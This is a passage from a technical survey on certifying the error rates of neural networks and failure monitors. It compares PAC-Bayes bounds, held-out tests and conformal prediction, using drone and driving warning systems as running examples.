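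The CIFAR-10 rows also show that the networks learned more from the images used to train the prior than from those used in the second stage. Giving the prior 70% of the data instead of 50% lowered the test error of all three networks by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. This change would have made little difference if the networks had learned as much from the images in either stage. The bound also fell for all three networks, although fewer images were left to compute it.

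If the convolutional network's training error on MNIST equalled its test error, a bound of 1.55% would allow a divergence of at most about 20, compared with thousands in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments. The gap between the bound and the test error still matters to anyone with enough labelled data for a separate test set. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from such a set.

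### Using all the data with a recursive bound

Because the data that trained the prior do not count towards $N$, the formula treats a prior trained on ten cases like one trained on 10,000. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to use the first part of the data again. Let $Q_1$ be the learned prior and $Q_2$ the final posterior. For any number $\gamma$,

$$R(Q_2)=\big[R(Q_2)-\gamma R(Q_1)\big]+\gamma R(Q_1).$$

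A bound on the expected loss of $Q_1$ can use the whole sample, even though part of the sample trained $Q_1$. The theorem allows a posterior to depend on any part of the sample, and $Q_1$ is a posterior with respect to an initial prior $Q_0$ that used no data. The bound then includes a term for the divergence between $Q_1$ and $Q_0$, which makes it looser.

The bracket is the excess cost of $Q_2$. It needs a bound from the second part of the data alone, with $Q_1$ as the prior, and the engineer must choose $\gamma$ without looking at that part. The excess cost of a single case has four possible values. It is 1 if only the new predictor errs, $1-\gamma$ if both err, 0 if neither errs, and $-\gamma$ if only the earlier one errs. The ordinary kl bound is loose for such a variable, because it treats it as if it jumped between the two extremes. Wu and colleagues instead write the excess cost $Z$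 as a sum of yes-or-no events:

$$Z=-\gamma+\gamma\,\mathbf 1[Z\ge0]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf 1[Z\ge1-\gamma]+\gamma\,\mathbf 1[Z=1].$$

They apply the kl inverse to each event and divide $\delta$ among the three.

The same step can be repeated. With $T$ stages and $E_t=R(Q_t)-\gamma R(Q_{t-1})$,

$$R(Q_T)=E_T+\gamma E_{T-1}+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}E_2+\gamma^{T-1}R(Q_1).$$

With eight stages and $\gamma=1/2$, the bound on the first stage has a weight of 1/128, so even a bound as high as 42% on $R(Q_1)$ would add only 0.3 percentage points to the final bound. The bound on $E_t$ uses the data from stage $t$ and all later stages, so only the bound on the last excess loss relies on the last portion of data alone.

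Wu and colleagues report that their procedure significantly outperformed earlier methods in experiments, but it does not always give a tighter limit. In the running example with 20,000 cases, half of them used for the prior, the ordinary method gives a limit of 11.7%. Suppose that on the second half the final posterior errs on 10% of cases, the learned prior errs on 12%, and both err on 9%. With $\gamma=1/2$, the limit on the excess loss is 5.7%. The limit on the learned prior's error rate is at least 13.1%, even if its divergence from $Q_0$ is zero. Adding half of this gives at least 12.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary method's limit. The recursive bound helps more when later stages still learn a lot, because the ordinary method then has a large divergence term and only part of the data to offset it.

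### Limits on next-token loss

The most successful approach for language models uses compression. Before seeing the data, an engineer fixes a code for describing networks and gives each network a prior probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}/\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the length of its description in bits. A posterior that puts all its weight on one network has a divergence from the prior of at most $\ell\ln2+2\ln\ell$, so the certificate applies to that single network without randomisation.

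For the bound to be informative, the description of the trained model has to be extremely short relative to the number of training documents. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about two billion bits, while OpenWebText, a public recreation of its training data, has only about eight million documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced SubLoRA, a method that trains only a small set of numbers, which determine the changes to all the weights, and then rounds and compresses these numbers.

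The bound limits the average log loss per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit, so the bound applies to predictions that mix the model's probabilities with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, for example, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits. The certified limit for the GPT-2 architecture was about 12 bits per token, whereas uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits. This proves that the compressed model learned something that carries over to new documents. But 12 bits is still the loss from guessing among about 4,000 equally likely tokens every time.

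In this bound, $N$ is the number of documents, for the same reason that it is the number of episodes for a monitor. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead counts individual tokens, using an inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on all earlier ones. Its result limits the expected loss on a freshly drawn next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text, so it does not directly cover new documents, whose contexts are different. The paper's bounds get tighter as models grow, provided the training text grows in proportion, partly because the loss of larger models varies less and their weights can be rounded more coarsely.

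Neither result limits the missed-failure rate of a monitor built from a language model. The bounds apply to web text, and a monitor reads records of episodes. Even if the engineer had trained and certified the model on such records, the certificate would bound the wrong loss. Suppose each record has 1,000 tokens and ends with one token for the verdict, "failure" or "success". If the model picks the more probable verdict and is wrong, it gave the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that token is at least 1 bit. The monitor's error rate is therefore at most its average loss in bits on the verdict token. But the certificate limits only the average over all tokens, and the whole loss could be on the verdict. To guarantee an error rate below 10%, the certified average would have to be below 0.0001 bits per token. If only 10% of episodes fail, it would have to be ten times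 smaller to guarantee a missed-failure rate below 10%. Certifying the verdicts directly, with a loss of 0 or 1 per episode, makes far more sense.

### Certifying an unmodified network through a surrogate

Most of these certificates apply to a network that has been randomised or compressed for the purpose. Bazinet and colleagues instead leave the target network unchanged and certify a second network, the surrogate. They then bound the target's error rate by adding the surrogate's certified bound to a limit on how often the two networks disagree. When both networks are fixed, this limit is the exact binomial form of the held-out bound, applied to unlabelled cases that neither network has seen. The method uses only the target's predictions, so the target can be any size and trained in any way.

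Bazinet and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST and a larger network, a ResNet18, for CIFAR-10. They set aside a fifth of the training data for measuring disagreement, ignored its labels, and repeated everything five times. The target networks had test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%. With 99% confidence, the average limits on their error rates were:

| How the surrogate was trained or certified | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
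|---|---|---|
| Random subset of the data | 1.78% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.88% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Subset chosen by a selection method | 21.50% | 81.13% |

Pick-To-Learn gradually builds a small training set, and its certificate is tighter when it needs fewer cases. The two older bounds that apply to unmodified networks were far looser. On MNIST, one based on the sizes of the weights was over 300 million percent, and one based on dividing the images into groups was 87%, just below the 90% error rate of guessing randomly among ten digits.

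The best and simplest surrogate was trained on a random subset of the training images and certified on the rest, so its certificate is an ordinary held-out bound. The PAC-Bayes surrogate had the second-best limit on CIFAR-10, but most of its ability came from training the prior on 60% or 70% of the images, and its divergence from this prior was only 1.6. The compressed surrogates also started from trained networks. The compressed part took up only about 40 bytes on MNIST and hardly improved the network on CIFAR-10.

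For both PAC-Bayes surrogates, the disagreement term was about as large as the surrogate's own error bound. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's error bound was 14.0%, and disagreement added 14.1 points. Part of the disagreement term is a correction for sampling. On MNIST, Bazinet and colleagues drew 2,000 networks to estimate the average disagreement. If these networks disagreed with the target on 1% of images and the failure probability were split equally among the bound's four parts, the correction for the draws alone would raise the 1% to 2%.

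They also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they had trained to sort Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. They trained the surrogate to imitate the target on the same unlabelled reviews they used to measure the disagreement between the two, so the disagreement bound has to hold for every possible surrogate at once, with a smaller share of $\delta$ for those with longer descriptions. They bounded the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors in the predicted probabilities but only linearly for larger ones, and which cannot exceed 0.18 with their settings. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a limit of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 but a limit of 0.152, which is close to the maximum and so excludes little. They report that their limits on the error rates of both models were below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

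A disagreement bound is useful even without a certified surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues rounded each weight of both language models to 4 bits and compared the rounded models with the originals. With the better of two rounding methods, the certified disagreement was about 2% for each model, so rounding changed each model's error rate by at most about two percentage points, whatever that rate was.

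An engineer could use the same argument to replace a failure monitor with a smaller, faster one, but she would have to account for when the monitors warn and how often failures occur. Both monitors can warn in a failing episode, one in time and the other too late. Without labels, she does not know when the failure happens, so she should count an episode as a disagreement unless both monitors first warn at the same frame or both stay silent. Disagreements can also be concentrated in failing episodes. If 10% of episodes fail and the monitors disagree on 2% of all episodes, all of them failing, the smaller monitor's missed-failure rate can be 20 percentage points higher than the original's.

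### Ranking networks by their bounds

The six CIFAR-10 certificates in the earlier table are in the same order as the networks' test errors. This is unsurprising because, with a learned prior and a small divergence, each certificate is close to an error rate measured on new images plus a margin, and the margins differ much less between networks than the error rates do.

Dziugaite and Roy's experiments tested the harder case of bounds without a learned prior. The limits from held-out data were always around 3%, but the PAC-Bayes bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, so almost none of that variation can come from differences in the error rate. Bazinet and colleagues got limits from 1.8% to 21.5% for the same MNIST network, depending on its surrogate. An engineer who compares two target networks by such limits may therefore end up comparing their surrogates.

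In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) studied ranking by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks while systematically varying width, depth, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout and the optimiser. (Weight decay and dropout are standard ways of reducing overfitting.) The team stopped training every network at the same low training loss, so that the networks differed mainly in how well they did on new images.

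For every network, they calculated over 40 measures that should increase with the gap between training and test performance, according to some theory or earlier experiment. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that it orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. A measure can score well by following a single influential setting, such as depth, so they also compared pairs that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings.

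Measures based on the size of the weights often failed, and some had a negative correlation, so they tended to rank the worse network higher. Measures derived from PAC-Bayes bounds and related measures of sharpness did best overall. Sharpness is how quickly training performance deteriorates when the weights change. Calculating these measures involved finding the largest random change to the weights that still let a network perform well on its training data. The bound was not adjusted for this choice, so an engineer could use the result to compare designs but not to guarantee an error rate.

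Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average score. A measure could order 90% of all pairs of networks correctly, and so score well on average, but be wrong whenever only the width changes. It would then mislead anyone who used it to choose a width. They therefore judged each measure by its worst result over many small experiments, each changing one setting, such as depth, width, learning rate or number of training images. They also allowed for random differences between training runs, since two networks with practically the same error rate have no meaningful order. By this stricter standard, no measure did better than chance, though several, including some based on PAC-Bayes, still did well on average.

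The worst case is a severe test because a measure can fail it on one unusual setting. But a theory meant to explain why some networks have lower error rates than others should not be wrong about whether changing something as basic as width raises or lowers the error rate.

### Whether the bounds explain generalisation

A bound can be close to the error rate without explaining it. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this precise for most PAC-Bayes bounds, including Maurer's and Catoni's. The theorem shows that the distribution of training losses among predictors drawn at random from the prior determines the best bound that any posterior can achieve. The architecture, the number of weights and the nature of the data affect this best bound only through that distribution.

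The bound depends on the posterior only through its training loss and its divergence from the prior. Favouring one of two predictors with the same training loss has no advantage, so the best posterior weights predictors by their training loss alone. Choosing a posterior over millions of parameters then amounts to choosing a distribution over error rates.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues were surprised that their larger networks did not have larger divergences. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that a larger network with a learned prior already has low error rates almost everywhere in the prior. Moving weight to the very best predictors would gain little, so the optimiser stops sooner. This also means that the bound does not explain why the larger network was better to begin with, because that improvement came from training the prior, which the theorem does not require anyone to explain.

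They also calculate that the simpler of Catoni's bounds can certify an error rate of 1.5% with 60,000 cases only if at least about $5\times10^{-11}$ of the prior's weight is on predictors with a training loss below 1%. Their example of a prior that falls short sorts the images of ten digits perfectly into 20 groups and then labels each group at random. It gets all the labels right with a probability of only about $10^{-20}$.

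This threshold reflects the looseness of Catoni's simpler bound more than a limitation of PAC-Bayes in general. Restricting the prior to the perfect predictors in the example gives a divergence of $\ln10^{20}=46$. Maurer's theorem with the kl inverse then bounds the error rate at about 0.1%, far below the 1.5% target. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would relax the requirements on the prior. Their general point still holds, because with 400 groups instead of 20, the prior probability of an error rate below 1.5% is less than $10^{-377}$. Restricting the prior to all predictors below that rate would then give a divergence of about 870, which is too large for even Maurer's bound to guarantee the target.

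Compression offers a partial solution. Lotfi and colleagues use a prior that favours simple networks, those with short descriptions, before any data arrive. In earlier work, they used such a prior to obtain tight bounds for image classifiers. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit this success to the idea that compressible networks generalise well. That idea comes from outside PAC-Bayes theory, which expresses it as a numerical bound.

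### An easy task without a useful bound

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, show that dependence on the prior can make a PAC-Bayes bound useless even for a very simple task. Each case is a point on a line, and the correct label is 1 to the right of an unknown threshold and 0 to the left. An engineer can learn the task by placing her threshold at the leftmost training point with label 1. With 10,000 training cases, her true error rate is below 0.05% with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution of the points.

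Livni and Moran prove that, for any prior and learning algorithm, a PAC-Bayes bound is useless on some data source whose labels a threshold separates perfectly. With a probability that does not shrink to zero, either the posterior predicts badly or its divergence from the prior is arbitrarily large. For example, suppose the prior spreads the threshold evenly between 0 and 1, but all the points lie within an interval of width $10^{-100}$. A posterior concentrated on this interval has a divergence of at least 230. Narrowing the interval increases the divergence without making the task any harder. Other priors work better at particular scales, but no prior works at every scale.

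The result applies only to bounds that use the KL divergence from a prior fixed before the source is known. It also needs an enormous number of possible points, because the guaranteed divergence grows no faster than the iterated logarithm of that number. The iterated logarithm is the number of times one has to take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. It is 5 for the $2^{64}$ values that fit in 64 bits, so the theorem does not rule out a good bound for any task in ordinary computer arithmetic.

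A learned prior avoids the problem. The engineer can choose a threshold using the first half of her data, then use it as both prior and posterior for the second half, which makes the divergence zero at every scale.

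## Comparison with held-out tests and conformal prediction

The most serious objection to PAC-Bayes certificates is that an engineer who can set episodes aside hardly needs them. The simulated drone monitor had a PAC-Bayes limit of 12.8% and a measured error rate of 10.1%. If an engineer runs a finished monitor on 10,000 fresh episodes and counts 1,010 errors, the exact binomial held-out bound limits its true error rate to 10.8% with 99% confidence. She doesn't need a prior, a KL divergence or a randomised predictor, and the certificate covers the network she installs.

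### The price of learning from the certified episodes

That comparison favors the held-out bound, because it uses 10,000 fresh episodes on top of the 20,000 used for training. With PAC-Bayes, the same episodes can be used to train the monitor and to bound its error rate. An engineer with only 20,000 episodes who wants a held-out bound has to train on one half and test on the other, which leaves her monitor with half as much training data.

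She can tolerate quite a large loss of this kind. A monitor that errs on 12.0% of the second half still gets a held-out limit of 12.8%. To justify the published certificate, the second half of the data would have had to lower the error rate by almost two percentage points, from 12.0% to 10.1%. With the kl inverse, the PAC-Bayes limit would be about 11.8%, and a one-point improvement would be enough. Farid and colleagues do not report how well their networks did before the second stage, but the small divergences suggest that this stage changed little.

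A PAC-Bayes bound covers every posterior, so the engineer can adjust a network's weights by gradient descent on the same episodes she uses to compute the bound. With a held-out test, she can only choose among finished monitors, and she must divide $\delta$ among them. If the best of ten monitors errs on 10.1% of the test episodes, the upper bound on its error rate is 11.1%. With 1,000 candidates and the same test error, the bound is 11.5%.

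The held-out bound has a larger advantage for missed failures. If a fixed monitor misses 200 of 1,000 fresh failures, the held-out bound on its miss rate is 23%, compared with 27% for the best PAC-Bayes bound at a divergence of 5. If it misses 20 of 100, the bounds are 31% and 44%.

### When there are only thirty cases

The case for PAC-Bayes should be strongest when data are so scarce that holding some out for testing makes the predictor much worse. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using artificial tasks in which a classifier had to label points on a line, with datasets of 30 or 60 points. To tune everything in favour of each type of bound, they trained a separate neural network on 80,000 such tasks to turn a small dataset into a classifier with the lowest possible limit on its error rate. They then compared the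 average limits, at 90% confidence, on 1,024 new tasks.

The best PAC-Bayes limits were slightly tighter than any from the Chernoff form of the held-out bound, which is the kl inverse with only $\ln(1/\delta)/N$ as its complexity term. The exact binomial form of the held-out bound was tighter than both, and it was tightest with 40% of the cases used for training and 60% for testing.

The certificate and the classifier gave opposite rankings, however. With 12 of 30 cases for training, the held-out method's classifiers had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes ones, which had learned from all 30. An engineer who needs the lowest number on a certificate should hold data out, and one who needs the monitor to work well should not. (She cannot test on 18 cases, retrain on all 30 and keep the certificate, because it belongs to the first monitor.)

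Part of the difference between the limits comes from the PAC-Bayes proof. The proof also works with other convex functions in place of the coin divergence, and each gives a different bound. Foong and colleagues show that none of these bounds can be tighter on average than Maurer's bound with its $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ term removed. Nobody has proved that this shortened bound is valid. Even if it is, it equals the Chernoff form only when the posterior is the same as the prior.

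For the drone monitor, the Chernoff form gives 11.0%, close to the exact 10.8%. The gap is larger with one error in 18 test cases and 90% confidence, where the Chernoff form gives 24.4% and the exact bound is 20.0%. The $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ term also matters more in small samples. With 30 cases, no errors and zero divergence, Maurer's bound gives 14.5%, while 18 held-out cases without an error give 12.0%.

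Langford's tutorial had found similar results on real data. Foong and colleagues report that its held-out bounds were tighter than its PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of about 145 cases. So having little data does not by itself make PAC-Bayes certificates tighter than held-out ones. They are tighter when training on the certified cases lowers the predictor's error rate by more than the complexity term adds to the bound.

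### A warning threshold from failing episodes

Conformal prediction leaves the network alone and chooses only the score at which it warns. Its guarantee depends on how a new case ranks among earlier ones, so the scores can come from any model. In the split version, the engineer proceeds as follows:

1. She trains a network that gives every frame a danger score.
2. She runs it on fresh episodes and notes the highest score before the failure in each failing one. These failing episodes are the calibration sample.
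3. She sorts the $n$ peak scores and makes the $k$-th lowest the threshold. The monitor warns as soon as a score reaches it.

If the next failing episode comes from the same source, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The monitor misses the failure only if the score takes one of the $k$ lowest places, so the probability of a miss is $k/(n+1)$.

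Suppose the engineer has 100 failures and wants the monitor to miss at most 5%. Since $5/101$ is 4.95% and $6/101$ is 5.9%, she uses the fifth-lowest peak score as the threshold. If the five lowest are 0.21, 0.34, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.47, the monitor warns when the score reaches 0.47. With fewer than 19 failures, even the lowest score is too high a threshold for a 5% target.

A bad network does not invalidate this guarantee, but it leads to more false alarms. The engineer can bound the false-alarm rate separately by using the successful episodes as a held-out test, since the threshold depends only on failing episodes. If 450 of 9,000 successful episodes set off a warning, the false-alarm rate is at most 5.6% with 99% confidence.

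### Valid on average, or for most samples

The 4.95% is an average over both the next failure and the calibration sample. An engineer has only one calibration sample, and her monitor's true missed-failure rate depends on it. With 100 failures and the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, that rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration samples and above 10% for about 2%.

Farid and colleagues demonstrate this on their toy problem, in which the monitor sees an observation but not the noise. With a target of 5%, the missed-failure rate averaged over many training sets was below the target, as expected, but the rates varied so much that many individual monitors exceeded it. More data would not prevent this. With 1,000 failures and the threshold set at the 50th-lowest score, 48% of monitors are still above 5%, though usually by less than a percentage point.

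So far the criticism is correct. Farid and colleagues then say that a version of conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees exists but is "computationally intractable except for very simple settings". They cite Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, which is about a different guarantee. Barber and colleagues want predictions to be reliable within subgroups of new cases, such as patients under 25. Their method uses the most cautious threshold over all subgroups that contain the new case, which they warn may be impossible to compute efficiently. In a footnote, they mention guarantees that hold for a given training sample and call them "very different".

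Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that split conformal prediction already has a high-probability guarantee, with an error rate slightly worse than the nominal one. The engineer only needs to choose a lower threshold to compensate.

Let $E$ be the highest missed-failure rate she will accept. The $k$-th lowest score is too high a threshold only if fewer than $k$ of the $n$ calibration scores fall in the lowest share $E$ of the score distribution. Each score falls there with probability $E$, so the threshold is safe with confidence $1-\delta$ if

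$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom ni E^i(1-E)^{n-i}\;\le\;\delta.$$

For 100 failures, $E=0.05$ and $k=1$, the sum is $0.95^{100}=0.006$. For $k=2$, it is 0.037. An engineer who wants 99% confidence therefore has to use the lowest score, 0.21 in the example, instead of the fifth-lowest. For 95% confidence, she can use the second-lowest.

| Failing episodes | Threshold for 5% on average | Threshold for 5% with 99% confidence |
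|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | None |
| 100 | 5th lowest | Lowest score |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 35th lowest |

The stricter threshold causes some additional false alarms and takes one binomial sum to compute. So making bad monitors rare takes little effort here, contrary to what Farid and colleagues suggest.

Vovk points out that this is close to Langford's exact held-out bound. With the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, the monitor misses $k-1$ of the calibration failures, and it gets the same limit as a monitor fixed in advance that misses $k-1$ failures in a test. Choosing the threshold on the same episodes does not loosen the limit because, as in the labelling method of Candès and colleagues, the error rate can only rise with the threshold. A PAC-Bayes bound has to cover changes to all the weights of a network, so it includes a divergence term that loosens it.

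The claim of intractability is better supported for conformal methods that do not split the data. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) restates Vovk's result, says that no comparable finite-sample guarantees were known beyond split conformal prediction, and studies that gap. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) treats the high-probability version as a standard variant.

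*Conformal Risk Control*, a 2024 conference paper, extends the idea from misses to other losses, such as the false negative rate and an accuracy score for text. It adjusts the output of a finished model so that the expected loss stays below a chosen level. This guarantee is again an average over calibration samples, so an engineer who wants one that holds with high probability needs a separate guarantee.

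### Conformal warning systems

Farid and colleagues compare their method with the conformal method in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). One application of the conformal method warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. A prediction model, Trajectron++, forecasts where the surrounding cars will go, and the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, with cars straight ahead counting as closer. The method sets its threshold using earlier situations that actually became dangerous, usually only about 50.

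On recorded traffic, the share of dangerous situations without a warning stayed below the 5% target. The false alarm rate was below 1% in many set-ups, both in driving and in robotic grasping. A worse score led to more false alarms but not to more missed dangers, as expected from the theory.

Luo and colleagues also prove that false alarms are unavoidable when there are too few earlier failures. If a rule uses only the new score's rank among $T$ earlier failures and guarantees a missed-failure rate of $\epsilon$ for any source, its false-alarm rate is at least $1-(1+T)\epsilon$. With nine failures and a 5% target, this minimum is 50%.

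Conformal prediction assumes less than a held-out or PAC-Bayes bound. It requires only that the calibration episodes and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent episodes from one source are exchangeable, but the reverse need not hold. For example, ten snippets from the same drive are not independent of each other, yet each one on its own is exchangeable with snippets from other randomly chosen drives. The guarantee holds for each snippet, although the misses may come in clusters.

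Luo and colleagues argue that this is good enough for a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. They attribute clustered misses to the test data, which nobody can control. Misses also cluster because all the company's cars share one threshold, so an unlucky calibration sample affects the whole fleet. With 50 dangerous situations, the usual rule sets the threshold at the second-lowest danger score, and there is a 28% chance that every car then misses more than 5% of dangers. The company can reduce this chance to 1% by using the stricter threshold, provided it has at least 90 independent dangerous situations.

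Luo and colleagues say that a high-probability guarantee needs a number of failures proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, while their average guarantee needs a number proportional to only $1/\epsilon$. Farid and colleagues draw a similar contrast. For a 5% limit with 99% confidence, the Hoeffding formula that Luo and colleagues use does require at least 921 failures. But they are wrong to call it the tightest possible up to constants. When a monitor misses no failures, the exact binomial form needs only about $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ of them, which gives the figure of 90 above. The high-probability guarantee then needs about five times the average guarantee's minimum of 19 failures, rather than the roughly fifty times implied by the Hoeffding formula.

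In newer work, labels come from people rather than recorded outcomes, so every example takes human effort. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a robot warning system that learns from human judgements of when a policy has gone wrong and is guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of future errors. An alert can also switch the robot to a backup mode. The system compares each situation with its nearest neighbours among the labelled ones, and for this kind of classifier the conformal calculation has a closed formula that does not require holding out any data.

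### What nobody can estimate case by case

None of these guarantees gives the probability that the monitor errs on one particular flight. Without further assumptions, no method can estimate that probability precisely, because the only direct evidence would come from other flights with exactly the same images, and no such flights exist. *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees* (Sammut, 2025) restates a theorem by Barber for the case where no exact input ever occurs twice. In that case, a confidence interval for the error probability at a single input cannot shrink to zero width, however much data the engineer collects, if it must be valid for every possible source.

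The usual solution is to assume that similar inputs have similar error probabilities. Sammut shows why this is a poor assumption for a classifier's errors. Suppose the probability of failure is 30% near the boundary where the monitor switches from silence to warning. The monitor then errs with a probability of 30% on the silent side and 70% on the warning side. These probabilities are equal only if the monitor switches where failure and success are equally likely, as an ideal monitor would.

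Prediction sets face the same obstacle. Vovk proves that if a method guarantees 95% reliability at every input, for every source, then its prediction set must include each label at least 95% of the time at almost every input that never recurs. A monitor with this guarantee would nearly always answer "failure or success" at such inputs. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a single input.

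Weakening the requirement helps little. Barber and colleagues consider predictions that must be 95% reliable in every subgroup containing at least 10% of cases. An engineer can always achieve this by demanding 99.5% reliability overall, because even if all the errors fall in one such subgroup, they make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals on a continuous outcome, no method can do essentially better than this crude solution. Applying it to missed failures raises the minimum number of failing episodes needed for the average guarantee from 19 to 199.

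Guarantees are much easier to obtain for groups chosen in advance. Vovk's conditional version of conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each category, so an engineer can calibrate one for fog and another for clear air if she has enough failures in both. Sammut applies this approach to error detection, using one dataset to divide the inputs into cells by the classifier's output probabilities and a second to compute a confidence interval for the error rate in each cell. With 200 cases in a cell and 95% confidence, the interval extends 9.6 percentage points on either side of the observed error rate.

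The detector flags a cell if the upper end of its interval reaches a chosen level. If the cell's true error rate is at or above that level, the detector flags it with at least the stated confidence. This guarantee applies to each cell separately and does not limit false alarms. On ImageNet, a classifier with an overall error rate of about 20% had error rates of 39% to 85% in some cells and at most 1.3% in others.

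The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly in most of Sammut's tests. At a 95% detection rate on CIFAR-10 with one network, the guaranteed method had a false-positive rate of 23.9%, compared with 22.8% to 27.0% for three methods without guarantees. With another network, its rate was 29.2%, and the lowest rate among the other three was 24.1%.

If the engineer lets all the networks in a posterior vote, she can also use the size of the majority as a sign of reliability. *Novel Bounds on the Probability of Misclassification in Majority Voting* (Cobbenhagen, Carè and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error rate among cases where the majority holds at least a given share of the weight. In its banknote example, a PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of ten classifiers to 4.5%, which gives a limit of 9.1% for the vote as a whole. The paper's simpler formula lowers this to 7.3% for cases where at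 least 79% of the weight agrees. That formula only helps if the average error is below about 8.6%, so it would not improve on the factor of two for a monitor with a limit of 11.7%. A second formula, which also uses how often the voters disagree, can give much lower limits.

Another option is to bound the share of inputs that have high error rates, without identifying those inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) develops such bounds for conformal methods. A crude version follows from Markov's inequality. If a monitor misses 5% of failures on average, at most 10% of failing episodes can be of a kind that it misses at least half the time.

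### Assumptions, guarantees and the failures they require

The last column of this table gives the fewest failing episodes needed to support a 5% limit on missed failures, if the monitor catches all of them. The confidence level is 99% for every method that has a confidence parameter, and the limits are exact binomial limits wherever those apply.

| Method | Assumption | What it certifies | What the probability runs over | Failures needed |
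|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out bound | Independent episodes from one source | Missed-failure rate of a monitor fixed beforehand | Test sample | 90 |
| PAC-Bayes within the failing class | The same, with a prior fixed beforehand | Average missed-failure rate of any posterior | Training sample | 153 with no divergence, 255 with a divergence of 5 |
| Split conformal, usual threshold | Episodes exchangeable with the next one | Chance of missing the next failure | Calibration sample and next failure together | 19 |
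| Split conformal, stricter threshold | Independent episodes from one source | Missed-failure rate at the chosen threshold | Calibration sample | 90 |
| Separate limits for groups | The same, with groups fixed beforehand | Missed-failure rate within each group | Calibration sample | 90 per group |

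## When deployment differs from the training sample

Every bound so far assumes that new episodes come from the source that produced the sample. The proof uses this assumption in its first step, where Maurer's limit on the exponential holds because the $N$ costs of a fixed predictor $f$ are independent draws with mean $R(f)$. If the engineer moves the drone to another region, the bound from her old sample still holds for $R(f)$ in the old region but doesn't cover flights in the new one.

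The change can be hard to notice. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of crashes into poles and 60% of crashes into wires, and the new region has more wires:

| Per 10,000 flights | Old source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes into poles | 800 | 400 |
| Crashes into wires | 200 | 600 |
| All crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes without a timely warning | 200 | 400 |

The drone policy fails in 10% of flights in both regions, but the missed-failure rate rises from 20% in the old region to 40% in the new one. The best certificate from the old sample, the within-class bound with a divergence of 5, put the upper limit on this rate at 27%. More flights in the old region would have brought that limit closer to 20%. The engineer might notice that the monitor warns less often in the new region, but a few extra false alarms could offset the drop in warnings.

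### A bound for nearby sources

Majumdar and colleagues extend the guarantee to every new source $D'$ whose KL divergence from the training source $D$ is at most $B$. They use the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the same change of measure that moved an average from the prior to the posterior in the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem. Here it moves an average over environments from $D$ to $D'$. With $R'(Q)$ for the expected cost under the new source,

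$$R'(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(D'\|D)+\ln\,\mathbb E_{E\sim D}\,\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\big[e^{C(f,E)}\big].$$

The posterior $Q$ is the same under both sources, so it adds nothing to the divergence. The first term is at most $B$ by assumption. The second is an average over the old source, which a PAC-Bayes bound can limit. Since $e^C$ lies between 1 and $e$, the rescaled cost $(e^C-1)/(e-1)$ lies between 0 and 1. Applying the additive form to this cost and undoing the rescaling gives

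$$R'(Q)\;\le\;B+\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\big[e^{C(f,E_i)}\big]+(e-1)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}\right).$$

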